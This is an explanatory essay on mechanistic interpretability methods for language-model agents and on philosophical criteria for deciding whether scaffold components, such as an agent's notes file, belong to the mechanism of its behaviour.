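# Mechanistic interpretability of language-model agents: locating mechanisms in the model, the scaffold or their interaction

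## Language models, scaffolds and the methods of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what an artificial neural network does by finding the internal parts that produce its behavior. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. It is usually compared to reverse engineering, in which someone who has only a program's machine code works out what the program computes and how. Much recent work in the field concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, and its best results come from narrow tasks in which a model receives one short, fixed text and predicts what comes next.

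Many language models now run inside a larger program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the commands in its output and feeds the results back. A system of this kind that acts over several steps is an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), reserves "scaffolding" for what the model works from (its instructions, tool descriptions and output format) and "harness" for the code that runs it, but notes that many developers use "harness" for everything except the model. In that broad sense, "scaffold" means everything around the model that calls it and handles its output: control code, prompts, tools and stored memory.

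When an agent does something surprising, the cause may be in the network, in the program around it, or in how the two interact. Interpretability researchers have mostly studied the network alone. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, describes interpretability work on agents as almost entirely absent from the literature.

### How a language model produces text

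A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The full sequence of tokens it receives at a given moment is its context. In a chat, this sequence contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the newest question. The model uses the context to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One such computation is called a forward pass.

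The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. A stack of layers then works on these vectors in order. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes something and adds the result, and the running sum is the residual stream. If $r_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(r_{\ell-1})$$

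and the stream after the last layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. This is convenient for anyone who wants to take the network apart. Because the final vector is a sum, it makes sense to calculate how much one layer contributed to it. The numbers that the network computes along the way, the residual stream included, are its activations.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. The MLP transforms the information already at each position, separately from the other positions. A word early in the context can therefore affect the prediction at the end only through attention.

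After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, which completes the forward pass. A sampling routine draws one token from this distribution, or takes the most likely one, and appends it to the context. The network then runs again on the longer context. A model call is one request to the model, from the prompt it receives to the end of the text it generates, so a call that produces 200 tokens involves about 200 forward passes. The weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout.

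### The scaffold and the agent loop

On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. As Hugging Face stresses, it has no memory between calls, and it can only express the intent to use a tool, by generating text in an agreed format. Some other program has to recognise that text and do what it specifies. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, write the resulting loop as follows, with $t$ counting the steps:

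1. The environment supplies an observation $o_t$, such as a web page, an error message or a user's question.
2. The agent encodes the observation as tokens, $x_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t)$.
3. It updates a history state, $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$.
4. It chooses an action, $a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t)$. The function $\pi$ is the agent's policy.
5. The action changes the environment from $\mathcal{E}_t$ to $\mathcal{E}_{t+1} = f_{\mathrm{env}}(\mathcal{E}_t, a_t)$, which returns a new observation $o_{t+1}$.

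The whole sequence of observations, model outputs and actions in one task is a trajectory.

This compact notation hides which parts of the agent do what. In most agents, $\mathrm{enc}$ and $u$ are largely ordinary code. The policy $\pi$ depends on the model, the prompt and the code that turns generated text into an executable command. The history state combines the most. Aghzal and colleagues count as memory the current context, the knowledge in the model's weights and whatever the agent retrieves from outside. These are stored in three different places, and only the context and the outside material change while the agent runs. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) formalizes the scaffold alone, as a set of possible states and a function that maps the current state and an action to the next state. The state determines what information is available to the language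 model at any given moment, so the model cannot use the contents of a file in the system that the code has not loaded.

For locating mechanisms, the most useful way to divide the scaffold is into text that reaches the model and everything else. The text, called the prompt scaffold, includes role instructions, tool descriptions and format templates. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the rest using a small coding agent he wrote in Python. When the model generates a tool call, his control code checks whether the tool exists, the arguments are valid, the user has to approve it, and the requested file is inside the project folder. Other code clips long tool outputs and summarises older parts of the session. Two files on disk hold the full transcript and a smaller "working memory" with the current task, important files and recent notes. Such files are an external store, meaning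 data that persists between model calls and that the scaffold can read back into the context.

The scaffold's control code affects the model only through the tokens the model receives. If a clipping routine cuts a log file just before the line with the error, the model receives a shorter log, perhaps with no sign that anything is missing. An observer who looks only at the final answer could easily blame the failure on poor reasoning. Raschka suspects that much of what looks like model quality is really context quality. This is a practitioner's judgement, offered without measurement, but the clipped log shows how it could be true.

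Findings about the bare model may therefore not hold for the agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) lists four ways the two differ: inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. Anyone who infers the agent's behaviour from the model's answers to questions assumes that none of these differences affects behaviour.

### Reading the activations: probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

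Some methods only observe the network, and others change it. The simplest observational method is the probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations for many labelled inputs to predict a property of each input, such as whether a sentence is true. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about that property.

Activations may carry information about a property without the network using it. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the causal gap, and add that a powerful enough probe can learn to compute the property itself. Their account of Othello-GPT illustrates both problems. Researchers trained this small network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, yet probes could recover the full state of the board from its activations. The first probes were nonlinear, so they might have been computing the board state themselves.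 Later work found that a linear probe, a much weaker tool, was enough once the researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Experimenters closed the causal gap by editing the board state represented in the activations, after which the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to label. Sparse autoencoders are a way of looking for features without labels. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for something a person can name, such as a language or a type of error. Single neurons are a poor guide to features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things; networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, by giving them directions that almost do not overlap. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a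 much longer vector $c$ in which nearly all entries are zero, then reconstructs the original as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|c\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then inspect the texts on which each entry is active and try to name it.

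The dictionary's entries are candidate features, and some are hard to label. One concept can be split across several entries, and rare entries are hard to interpret. The dictionary also depends on its training data, so an autoencoder trained on ordinary web text may have no entry for something that matters only when a model uses tools. A feature can also be active without affecting the model's behavior, so activity alone is not evidence of a causal role.

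Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a sparse set of features, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. It therefore approximates the layer's computation and can stand in for the layer, so researchers can use it to trace which features at one layer feed which features at the next. But a transcoder can match the layer's output on most inputs while computing it differently, so researchers need to check findings from transcoders by intervening on the original network.

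### Changing the activations: patching and steering

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another and records what happens to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a capable model completes with "Rome". To find out which parts of the network supply the city, the experimenter needs a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in". The procedure is then short:

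1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of every MLP layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one layer overwrite the MLP output with the saved one.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of an undisturbed run.
4. Repeat for each of the other layers.

If the patch at some layer moves the prediction from Rome towards Paris, that layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The result doesn't show whether the layer also carries information about the sentence being English or being a statement about a place, because both prompts share those properties. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the second prompt, the same procedure would find where the model represents the language. Patching traces only the differences between two prompts, so what the experiment can find depends on the choice of the second prompt.

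The copying can also go the other way, from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, and the experimenter then looks for patches that bring "Rome" back. Van Duijn and colleagues give a standard measure for this direction:

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{patched}) - P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{Louvre})}{P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{Colosseum}) - P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{Louvre})}$$

Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.80 after the Colosseum prompt and 0.02 after the Louvre prompt, and that one patch raises the second probability to 0.41. The effect is 0.39 divided by 0.78, or one half, which means the patch restores half of the difference between the two prompts.

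Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions test different things. Breaking a good run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while repairing a bad run tests whether it is sufficient. If a component C responds only when A and B are both in order, breaking A alone ruins the output. Repairing A alone has no effect, because B is still wrong, and the experimenter may conclude that A is irrelevant. If C needs only one of the two, repairing A alone restores the output and breaking A alone has no effect. Real networks contain such redundancy. Researchers have found backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does a job, and one study put the compensation at about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

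The choice of measure also affects how results look. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability, so two equal contributions to a logit can look very different when measured as probabilities. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits, here Rome minus Paris. Even a well-measured result applies only to the kind of prompt that produced it. The method also needs two runs that differ in one controlled respect, which is much harder to arrange for an agent on a live website than for a four-word sentence.

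In steering, which needs no second run, the experimenter adds or subtracts a direction in the activations, often one found by a probe, while the model generates text. If adding a supposed "refusal" direction makes the model more likely to refuse requests, the direction can influence refusals. This causal evidence is limited, because it doesn't show which components normally write the direction into the residual stream or whether the model relies on it without the intervention. A direction may also be partly specific to the prompt's wording. Aghzal and colleagues found one in a web agent that lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions.

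### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. Suppose the context contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later. An attention head in an early layer records at B's position that the previous token was A. At the second A, a head in a later layer uses this information to locate B and copy it forward as the prediction. Neither head could do this alone. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe a larger circuit of 26 attention heads that works out who receives the milk in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

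Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit is faithful. They also want the circuit to be complete, meaning that it leaves out no other pathway that produces the same behaviour. Few claim to have found the smallest set of parts that can produce the behaviour. A verified circuit is the closest the field has to a full explanation, and it explains a computation inside the network for the family of prompts on which researchers tested it.

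### An agent that takes a note

In a very small example agent, the prompt scaffold describes one tool, `save_note`, which appends a line to a file named `notes.txt`. The agent's control code pastes the contents of that file into the context at the start of every session.

At $t = 1$ a user writes that her locker code is 4417 and that she will need it tomorrow. The notes file is empty, so the context holds the instructions, the tool description and her message. The model generates a call to `save_note` with the text "locker code is 4417". The call is only text, and the file stays empty until the control code recognises the call, checks it and writes the line. This changes $\mathcal{E}_1$ to $\mathcal{E}_2$.

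At $t = 2$ the observation is a short message that the note is saved. The model generates a confirmation for the user, the session ends, and the control code discards the context. Her message did not change the model's weights, so the saved code remains only in the file.

The next day, at $t = 3$, she asks for her locker code. The control code opens a new session and builds $h_3$ from the instructions and the notes file, so the digits 4417 are in the context again. The model generates "Your locker code is 4417".

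To study how the agent remembered the locker code, an interpretability researcher could examine the last model call. She might prepare a second notes file that differs only in the digits, patch activations between the two runs, and find the attention heads that carry the digits from the note to the answer. An induction circuit is plausible, since the answer repeats the words "locker code is", which come just before the digits in the note. This would help explain how the model reads the note, but not why the note existed, which depended on the first model call, the tool description and the code that wrote the file.

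Other experiments would show that the agent's recall depends on both the file and the network. If someone deletes the file overnight, the agent cannot answer, even though the network is unchanged. If someone alters a digit in the file, the agent will most likely give the altered code just as fluently. If a researcher disables the heads that copy the digits, the agent fails even with the file intact. Van Duijn and colleagues compare an agent's external storage to a notebook. They cite the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a notebook its owner reliably consults can play the role of biological memory and should then count as part of the cognitive system. A critic could reply that the file is merely input, no different from the user typing her code in again. Dependence alone cannot settle the matter, because the agent also depends on the computer's power supply, which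 nobody would count as part of how it remembers. These experiments therefore leave open whether the mechanism of remembering lies in the heads that copy the digits, in the file and the code that loads it, or in the way these work together.

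## When something counts as part of a mechanism

The note-taking agent depends on its power supply as much as on its notes file. Most people would count the file as part of how the agent remembers and leave out the electricity, but it is hard to say what justifies the difference. Neuroscientists have the same problem with the heart. A person needs a beating heart to complete a word in a memory test, yet the heartbeat is only a background condition of the memory. Philosophers of science have been looking for the rule behind such judgements since the early 2000s, and their proposals are as easy to try on software as on animals.

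### A mechanism is always a mechanism for something

In 2007, Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, summed up the usual definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that together they exhibit the phenomenon someone wants to explain. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. Machamer, Darden and Craver introduced this pair of terms in 2000.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the definition with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when someone touches its head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons pass the signal on, and muscles contract. These parts are constitutively relevant to the reflex, meaning that they are working parts of its mechanism. Many other parts of the worm are not, and neither is its evolution, which explains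 why the worm has the reflex but plays no part in carrying it out. Philosophers call an explanation by earlier causes etiological.

Under this definition, we can ask for the mechanism of something the worm does, but not of the worm itself, and the same is true of agents. Suppose a researcher asks why the network gave a high probability to the digits 4417 after the words "Your locker code is". This phenomenon begins with the context of that one model call and ends with the probabilities, which attention heads and MLPs compute from the context. The notes file helped produce the context, so it is part of the event's history rather than its mechanism, much as evolution is for the worm. Now suppose she asks why the agent remembered on Tuesday what the user had told it on Monday. This phenomenon begins with Monday's message and ends with Tuesday's answer. The agent uses the file between those two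 points, so the file can be part of the mechanism.

The two answers don't conflict. Some disputes over whether "the model" or "the scaffold" did something would probably end if both sides named the behaviour they had in mind. A researcher can choose which behaviour to explain, but which parts produce it is a matter of fact. Craver and colleagues add that the boundary of a mechanism need not follow the boundary of any object. Sending a signal from one nerve cell to another, for example, involves both cells. By the same reasoning, when the phenomenon is something the whole agent does, its mechanism need not stop at the edge of the network.

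### Craver's test, run on the notes file

Write $X$ for the candidate part and $\varphi$ for what it does, $S$ for the whole and $\psi$ for the phenomenon. On Craver's mutual manipulability account, three conditions together are enough to show that $X$'s $\varphi$-ing is constitutively relevant to $S$'s $\psi$-ing:

1. $X$ is part of $S$.
2. In the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to $X$'s $\varphi$-ing changes $S$'s $\psi$-ing.
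3. In the same conditions, some change to $S$'s $\psi$-ing changes $X$'s $\varphi$-ing.

The changes must be ideal interventions, a notion Craver borrowed from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y affects Y only through X. So when an ideal intervention sets $\varphi$ to some value $\varphi_1$, $\psi$ takes a value $f(\varphi_1)$, and when one sets $\psi$ to $\psi_1$, $\varphi$ takes a value $g(\psi_1)$. An experimenter can test condition 2 from the bottom up, by destroying or stimulating a neuron and watching the animal, and condition 3 from the top down, by getting the animal to perform the behavior and recording from the neuron.

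In the agent's case, $X$ is the notes file, and $\varphi$ is storing the line about the locker. $S$ is the scaffolded system, and $\psi$ is remembering the code overnight. If an experimenter changes 4417 to 4471 in the file during the night, the agent will most likely answer 4471 in the morning, which meets condition 2. If the user gives a different code on Monday, the file will contain a different line, which meets condition 3.

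Condition 1 helps less than it seems to, because the choice of what $S$ stands for, rather than an experiment, determines whether the file meets it. The file is part of $S$ if the experimenter lets $S$ stand for the whole scaffolded system, but not if a critic lets $S$ stand for the network. Craver and colleagues dropped the condition in 2021, arguing that parthood is trivially true if $S$ simply names whatever takes part in $\psi$-ing.

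Stating the phenomenon as a contrast keeps the power supply out of the mechanism. Without a contrast, the supply meets condition 2, because cutting the power ends the recall. It also seems to meet condition 3. Although the mains voltage stays the same whether or not the agent remembers anything, a graphics processor draws more current while a network runs, so the current changes when the agent recalls something. But whether the agent answers 4417 or 4471 depends on the contents of the file and makes no systematic difference to the current. Activation patching likewise traces only what differs between two prompts.

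Craver's official position is that a part is irrelevant when both manipulations fail, and that the case is open when only one works. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, show that he sometimes ruled a part out after a single failure. In his 2007 book he excluded changes in blood flow from the mechanisms of cognitive tasks because blocking the increase in flow doesn't stop anyone from performing the task, even though the flow changes whenever people perform it. Much of the later argument is about whether he was entitled to exclude parts this way.

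### Why nobody can change the whole by itself

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, attacked condition 3. Their argument needs three assumptions, and most of Craver's allies accept all of them:

- A phenomenon cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes. Philosophers express this by saying that the phenomenon supervenes on its parts.
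- An ideal intervention on the phenomenon, with respect to a part, reaches the part only through the phenomenon.
- A whole does not cause its own parts, nor do they cause it, because causes and effects must be distinct and a whole overlaps with its parts.

By the first assumption, any intervention that changes the phenomenon also changes at least one of its parts. The phenomenon doesn't cause its parts, so the intervention must change the part by a separate route, which means it isn't ideal. This applies to every mechanism, so no ideal top-down interventions exist. If the test is a necessary condition as well as a sufficient one, then nothing is part of any mechanism, which is absurd.

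Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The touch triggers a release of potassium ions in certain cells, which then lose pressure. The folding consists of these changes, although the touch looks like an intervention on the plant's movement itself. Similarly, changing the code in Monday's message looks like an intervention on the agent's remembering. But the message reaches the file through the network and the control code, and an experimenter has no separate "remembering" to adjust while leaving those alone.

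Woodward later relaxed his definition to make exceptions for things related by supervenience. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that under the relaxed definition, parts and wholes count as causes of each other, which contradicts the third assumption. They make the theory consistent by adding that a cause must be able to change strictly before its effect does. Even then, if every intervention on the whole also directly changes the parts (which they call a fat-handed intervention), the fact that whole and part change together is no evidence that one is a component of the other.

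Their remedy is to keep looking for a way to change the phenomenon without changing any of the proposed parts. If every attempt fails, the best explanation is that the phenomenon consists of those parts. This conclusion is inductive, so a later experiment could overturn it.

This search is quite practical in an agent. One hypothesis might be that overnight recall consists only of activations in the network. A line of control code that swaps two digits in the finished text before the user sees it would change the answer without changing any activation, so the hypothesis is false. The criterion is less useful for deciding what to add to a list of parts, because any list that meets it will still meet it with an extra item. The manipulations in Craver's test are therefore needed to show that the file is part of the mechanism.

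### Between the input and the output

Craver, Glennan and Povich accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, but deny that scientists ever needed to. They now treat the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input, $\psi_{in}$, to an output, $\psi_{out}$, and a top-down experiment as one that starts this process at the input. A part is constitutively relevant if it lies causally between the two, meaning that the input affects the part and the part's activity helps to produce the output. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed this, and called it surprising that many relations between parts and wholes would then be causal.

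Their revised criterion, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions, which are jointly sufficient. With Monday's message as the input, Tuesday's answer as the output and the user's question asked as usual, they run as follows on the notes file:

- **Block the part.** If the experimenter starts the process and prevents the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur. She makes the file read-only before the user gives her code, and on Tuesday the agent has no code to report.
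- **Drive the part.** If she produces the activity herself, the output occurs. She types the line into the file by hand, and the agent reports a code that no user ever gave it.
- **Watch the part.** If she starts the process normally and the output occurs, she also detects the activity. She finds the line in the file on Monday evening.
- **Match the values.** The activity she blocks or produces must be of the same kind, and within an overlapping range, as the activity she observes in normal runs.

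The matching condition rules out experimental changes to a part that would not occur in normal operation. Brushing a worm's head makes one of its neurons fire faster. Stimulating that neuron hard enough can kill it, but brushing the head cannot. For the notes file, the planted line should look like something the agent would write. Pasting five thousand words of instructions into the file might also change Tuesday's answer, but we would learn little from them about how the agent remembers. Similarly, an experimenter who steers a model by adding a direction at ten times the strength it has in any normal run may get a striking change in behaviour and still not know what the direction does at its usual strength.

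The file meets all four conditions for overnight recall, so it is part of the mechanism of overnight recall. It does not meet them all for the narrower question about the network's probabilities. If a researcher holds the context of the last model call fixed, editing the file does not change those probabilities.

Craver and colleagues describe two kinds of part that their criterion misses. The first is a part that has a backup. Either of a person's two kidneys can keep the concentration of the blood plasma in range, so removing one usually has no visible effect. Similarly, an agent that keeps both a full transcript and a notes file could lose either without forgetting the code, and a network with backup heads can still perform a task after losing the head that normally performs it.

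The other kind is a part that never changes. A bicycle's bottom bracket is the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. Pedalling can't move the bicycle without it, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and stimulating the bracket doesn't move the bicycle. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component. Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket cannot lie causally between the pedalling and the motion if the pedalling has no effect on it. They compare it to the oxygen in a forest fire, which affects what a burning match can do but isn't a link in the causal chain from the match to the fire.

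Much of an agent resembles that bracket. Training fixed the weights, and no message changes them. The tool description comes at the start of the context, and attention heads attend only to the current token and earlier ones, so the activations over the description are the same whatever the user writes afterwards. Deleting the description stops the agent from saving notes, but an experimenter who looks for parts that respond to the input will never find it. This is a problem for anyone who counts the weights as part of the mechanism but treats the prompt scaffold as mere surroundings, because being fixed would be as much a reason to exclude the weights as the tool description.

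### What the revised criterion cannot do

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the 2021 theory abandons the view Craver set out to defend, that constitution is a different relation from causation. On their account, an activity on a causal path between two events is an intermediate cause, and finding it is ordinary causal discovery. They also object that the experimenter no longer manipulates the phenomenon itself. If the phenomenon is the relation between touch and retreat, then touching the worm doesn't change it, but rewiring the worm's brain would. Losing the distinction between constitution and causation is serious for philosophers who believe in a separate, non-causal kind of explanation. It matters much less to someone debugging an agent, who mainly wants to know which parts carry the influence and already has good tools for tracing causal paths.

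A more practical defect is that a researcher cannot use the criterion to show that a component of the scaffold is irrelevant. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a component that fails them may still be part of the mechanism. Defenders of extended cognition, the view that thinking can take place partly outside the head, have adopted the criterion to settle their disputes. Baumgartner and Casini reply that it is biased in the defenders' favour, because it could never show that something outside the body is not part of a cognitive process.

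The word "between" is also ambiguous. If it means only that some causal path leads from the input through the part to the output, then watching the part and either blocking or driving it would be enough, and the matching condition would be unnecessary. If it means that an influence can travel that whole path in one run, the four conditions are too weak. Baumgartner and Casini describe a drug that lowers testosterone, which causes hair to grow when it falls below a certain threshold. If the drug cannot lower testosterone that far, it makes nobody's hair grow, even though each link is causal. They then construct a system that meets all four conditions even though no influence ever passes through the part.

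Their construction uses abstract variables, but an agent could have the same structure. Suppose the control code has two settings. In one, save-only, the agent writes notes to a file but never loads them, and a stored transcript carries facts to the next session. In the other, load-only, the agent reads notes that an administrator maintains but never writes any. Under save-only, a researcher sees the user's code in the file and the right answer the next day. Under load-only, she can make the answer wrong by deleting a line from the file, or right by inserting one. All four conditions hold, with matching values, but no user's message affects an answer through the file under either setting.

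As a remedy, Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard test for contributing causes. The researcher keeps the background stable, blocks every route except the one being tested, changes the input and checks whether the output still changes. For an agent, this means blocking the route through the transcript and running every experiment on the same scaffold configuration, even if the software receives updates every few days.

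### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers's 1998 argument that a notebook can belong to a person's memory is the best-known attempt to draw the boundary of a mind more widely. It involves two people who want to visit a museum. Inga recalls the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything important in a notebook, and looks the address up. The argument has four steps:

1. Inga believed that the museum was at that address before she called it to mind, because the information was stored in her memory and ready for use.
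2. The information in Otto's notebook does for him what the information in Inga's memory does for her.
3. Location alone should not decide what counts as cognitive. If something outside the head does a job that people would readily call cognitive if it happened inside, it is cognitive outside too. This is the parity principle.
4. So the notebook is part of Otto's memory, and he believed that the museum was at that address before he opened it.

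The second step is true only of notebooks that meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The notebook must be a constant in Otto's life, its information must be directly available without difficulty, and he must automatically endorse what he finds there. They also suggest, more tentatively, that he should have consciously endorsed the information in the past.

The agent's file meets the main conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does. The control code loads it at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't even have to decide to look. A researcher could test whether the network endorses the contents by altering a digit and measuring how often the agent repeats it without question.

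Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accept that Otto depends on the notebook but deny that anything follows about what his memory consists of. They think people who infer that the notebook is part of his memory confuse being coupled to a process with being part of it. The notebook may only be feeding information to a process in Otto's head, however fast, reliable or tight the connection is. A critic would make the same objection to counting the notes file as part of the agent's memory, and it succeeds against anyone who argues from dependence alone.

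Adams and Aizawa's objection has less force against causal betweenness, because the two sides are explaining different things. Adams and Aizawa want to know which processes are cognitive, and no experiment on the file will settle that. A researcher who asks how Monday's message produced Tuesday's answer is asking about a behaviour of the whole system, and the file is on the causal path to that behaviour whether or not anyone calls it cognitive. The objection regains its force if she writes that "the model remembered", because that attributes the whole process to one component.

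### Access time as a test of membership

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn the parity argument into an engineering criterion. They interpret constancy and direct availability as a limit on access time. An external store is eligible to be an agent's working memory if reading and writing take little time compared with one reasoning step, which in their agents is one model call. It becomes working memory when the agent's loop is built to consult it, since only the control code can make the agent use and trust the store.

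They express "cheap" as a number. Let $\beta$ be the largest share of total time that memory may take up, $r$ the length of a reasoning step and $c$ the cost of one retrieval. The number of retrievals the agent can afford per step is then

$$f_{max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{r}{c}$$

With a share of one tenth and a step of one second, retrieval from a store inside the agent's own process takes about 117 microseconds, including converting the query into a searchable vector, and the agent has time for about 950 retrievals per step. With a cloud database and a remote conversion service, a retrieval takes about 312 milliseconds, and the agent has time for only 0.36 per step, so it cannot look something up at every step. Khan and Lipizzi also apply the formula to people and get roughly 0.6 to 2 for human working memory. They classify Otto's notebook as extended long-term memory because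 he needs seconds to find a page.

Their main experiment gave a model 24 security alerts to sort over four turns. Half were reworded duplicates of earlier alerts, and the model could see only the last four exchanges. Before each investigation, control code checked a store for an equivalent earlier one and blocked repeats. The checks had a total time limit of 100 milliseconds per turn, and the experimenters varied only how long the store took to answer. With the in-process store, the agent repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations. It repeated 1.4 to 1.6 on average with an extra delay of 15 milliseconds, and 7.2 with 110 milliseconds, which was too long for even one check to finish within the limit. They ran two models on five workloads per condition and report $p = 0.0079$ for the contrast between the fastest and slowest stores, the smallest value a two-sided test of five runs against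 five can give.

The result is clear, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the language of extended minds suggests. Khan and Lipizzi acknowledge that the slow store returned the same correct answers as the fast one. Delay did damage only because the budget made the agent skip checks. Access time therefore mattered by determining whether the agent's past actions could influence its next one through the store. In Baumgartner and Casini's terms, a slow store is on an active causal route when the agent still consults it, but not when it is too slow for the budget.

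A second experiment shows that a store's speed does little on its own. In a conversation about planning a trip, the user mentioned five requirements early on, which later dropped out of the few messages the model could see. With no means of keeping them, four GPT-5-class models recalled none of the five in any run. Recall rose to five out of five when the models were told to restate every requirement, but they then had to repeat the list in each reply. When they instead had a fast store and tools for saving and recalling, they averaged between 3.6 and 4.8. The store kept all 244 items the agents saved, but the agents read it only once per run, through a tool that returned eight items, several of them duplicates saved in slightly different words. When the experimenters added code that silently skipped duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. Khan and Lipizzi do not call this store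 working memory, because nothing in the loop made the agent consult it at each step.

By their standard, the note-taking agent's file isn't working memory either. A program can read a short text file very quickly, but the control code reads this one only once per session.

Khan and Lipizzi concede that none of this would persuade Adams and Aizawa, and claim only that a fast, well-connected store plays the same functional role as the context window, which researchers already call the agent's working memory. Anyone who rejects that usage can still accept the measurements without the philosophical claim.

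Access time also has a drawback as a general test of what belongs to a mechanism, because the threshold is relative to the length of a reasoning step. A store with a delay of 110 milliseconds counts as working memory if the model is slow enough, a consequence Khan and Lipizzi accept. Replacing a slow model with a fast one could therefore push the same store out of the agent's working memory, even if the same text still travelled the same route and produced the same answer. That may be a reasonable way to use the term "working memory", but nothing relevant to explaining the answer would have changed.

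### Explaining the model or explaining the system

If the notes file is part of the mechanism of overnight recall, mechanistic interpretability may not be able to explain that behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field in a way that seems to exclude such behaviour. They require explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Ontic explanations refer to things that really exist in the network, not just to useful fictions. Causal-mechanistic explanations follow each step from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps.

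The model is the network alone. A language model system is any software that uses the network to produce something useful, even if it adds only a sampling method. A model-level explanation accounts for the probability distribution that the network produces in isolation. A model-level researcher can therefore explain why a token was likely, but why it was generated is partly a question about the system, because a sampling routine drew it.

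Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this restriction to the network historically contingent and note that a causal-mechanistic approach to whole systems is conceivable. In a footnote, they suggest that a new field could explain systems and might build on interpretability research. They also acknowledge a drawback of the restriction. "Though models may think, only systems behave," they write, and they expect difficulty with systems that have something like an extended mind, where a feature inside the network might be only a pointer to a process elsewhere. The note-taking agent could easily contain such a feature, active whenever the answer has to come from the notes. A researcher who found it would still not know what the notes contain or how they got there.

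The definition therefore leaves open where the mechanisms of an agent's behavior are located. It covers only phenomena that begin with a context and end with a distribution, and by definition the mechanisms of these lie in the network. A field can reasonably limit its subject this way, but the limit is not evidence that the scaffold is unimportant. A team that examines only the network can find causes only there, so its results can't show whether the scaffold mattered.

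For agents, two of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four requirements also conflict, because a model-level explanation cannot always give an unbroken causal chain. In overnight recall, the code the agent later recalls exists only in a file for several hours between sessions, so an explanation that stays inside the network has a gap. To close it, a researcher has to include the control code and the file. Including them is compatible with the other requirements, because the file is real, its role is causal, and a wrong claim about it is easy to refute. The researcher can also read the source of the control code, which no one can do for a circuit.

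The unit of analysis should therefore depend on the phenomenon. For a surprising probability, the unit is a single forward pass. For a sentence that goes wrong halfway through, it is the whole model call, including the sampler, because each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next. For something the agent remembers, or a mistake that builds up over twenty actions, it is the trajectory and any information that entered it from the external store.

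### What an internal state represents

Interpretability researchers usually want to say what a component represents as well as where it is, but what it represents is difficult to determine from the network's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from Harding's work. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Misrepresentation means that patching the pattern into a run where the property is absent makes the network more likely to treat the property as present.

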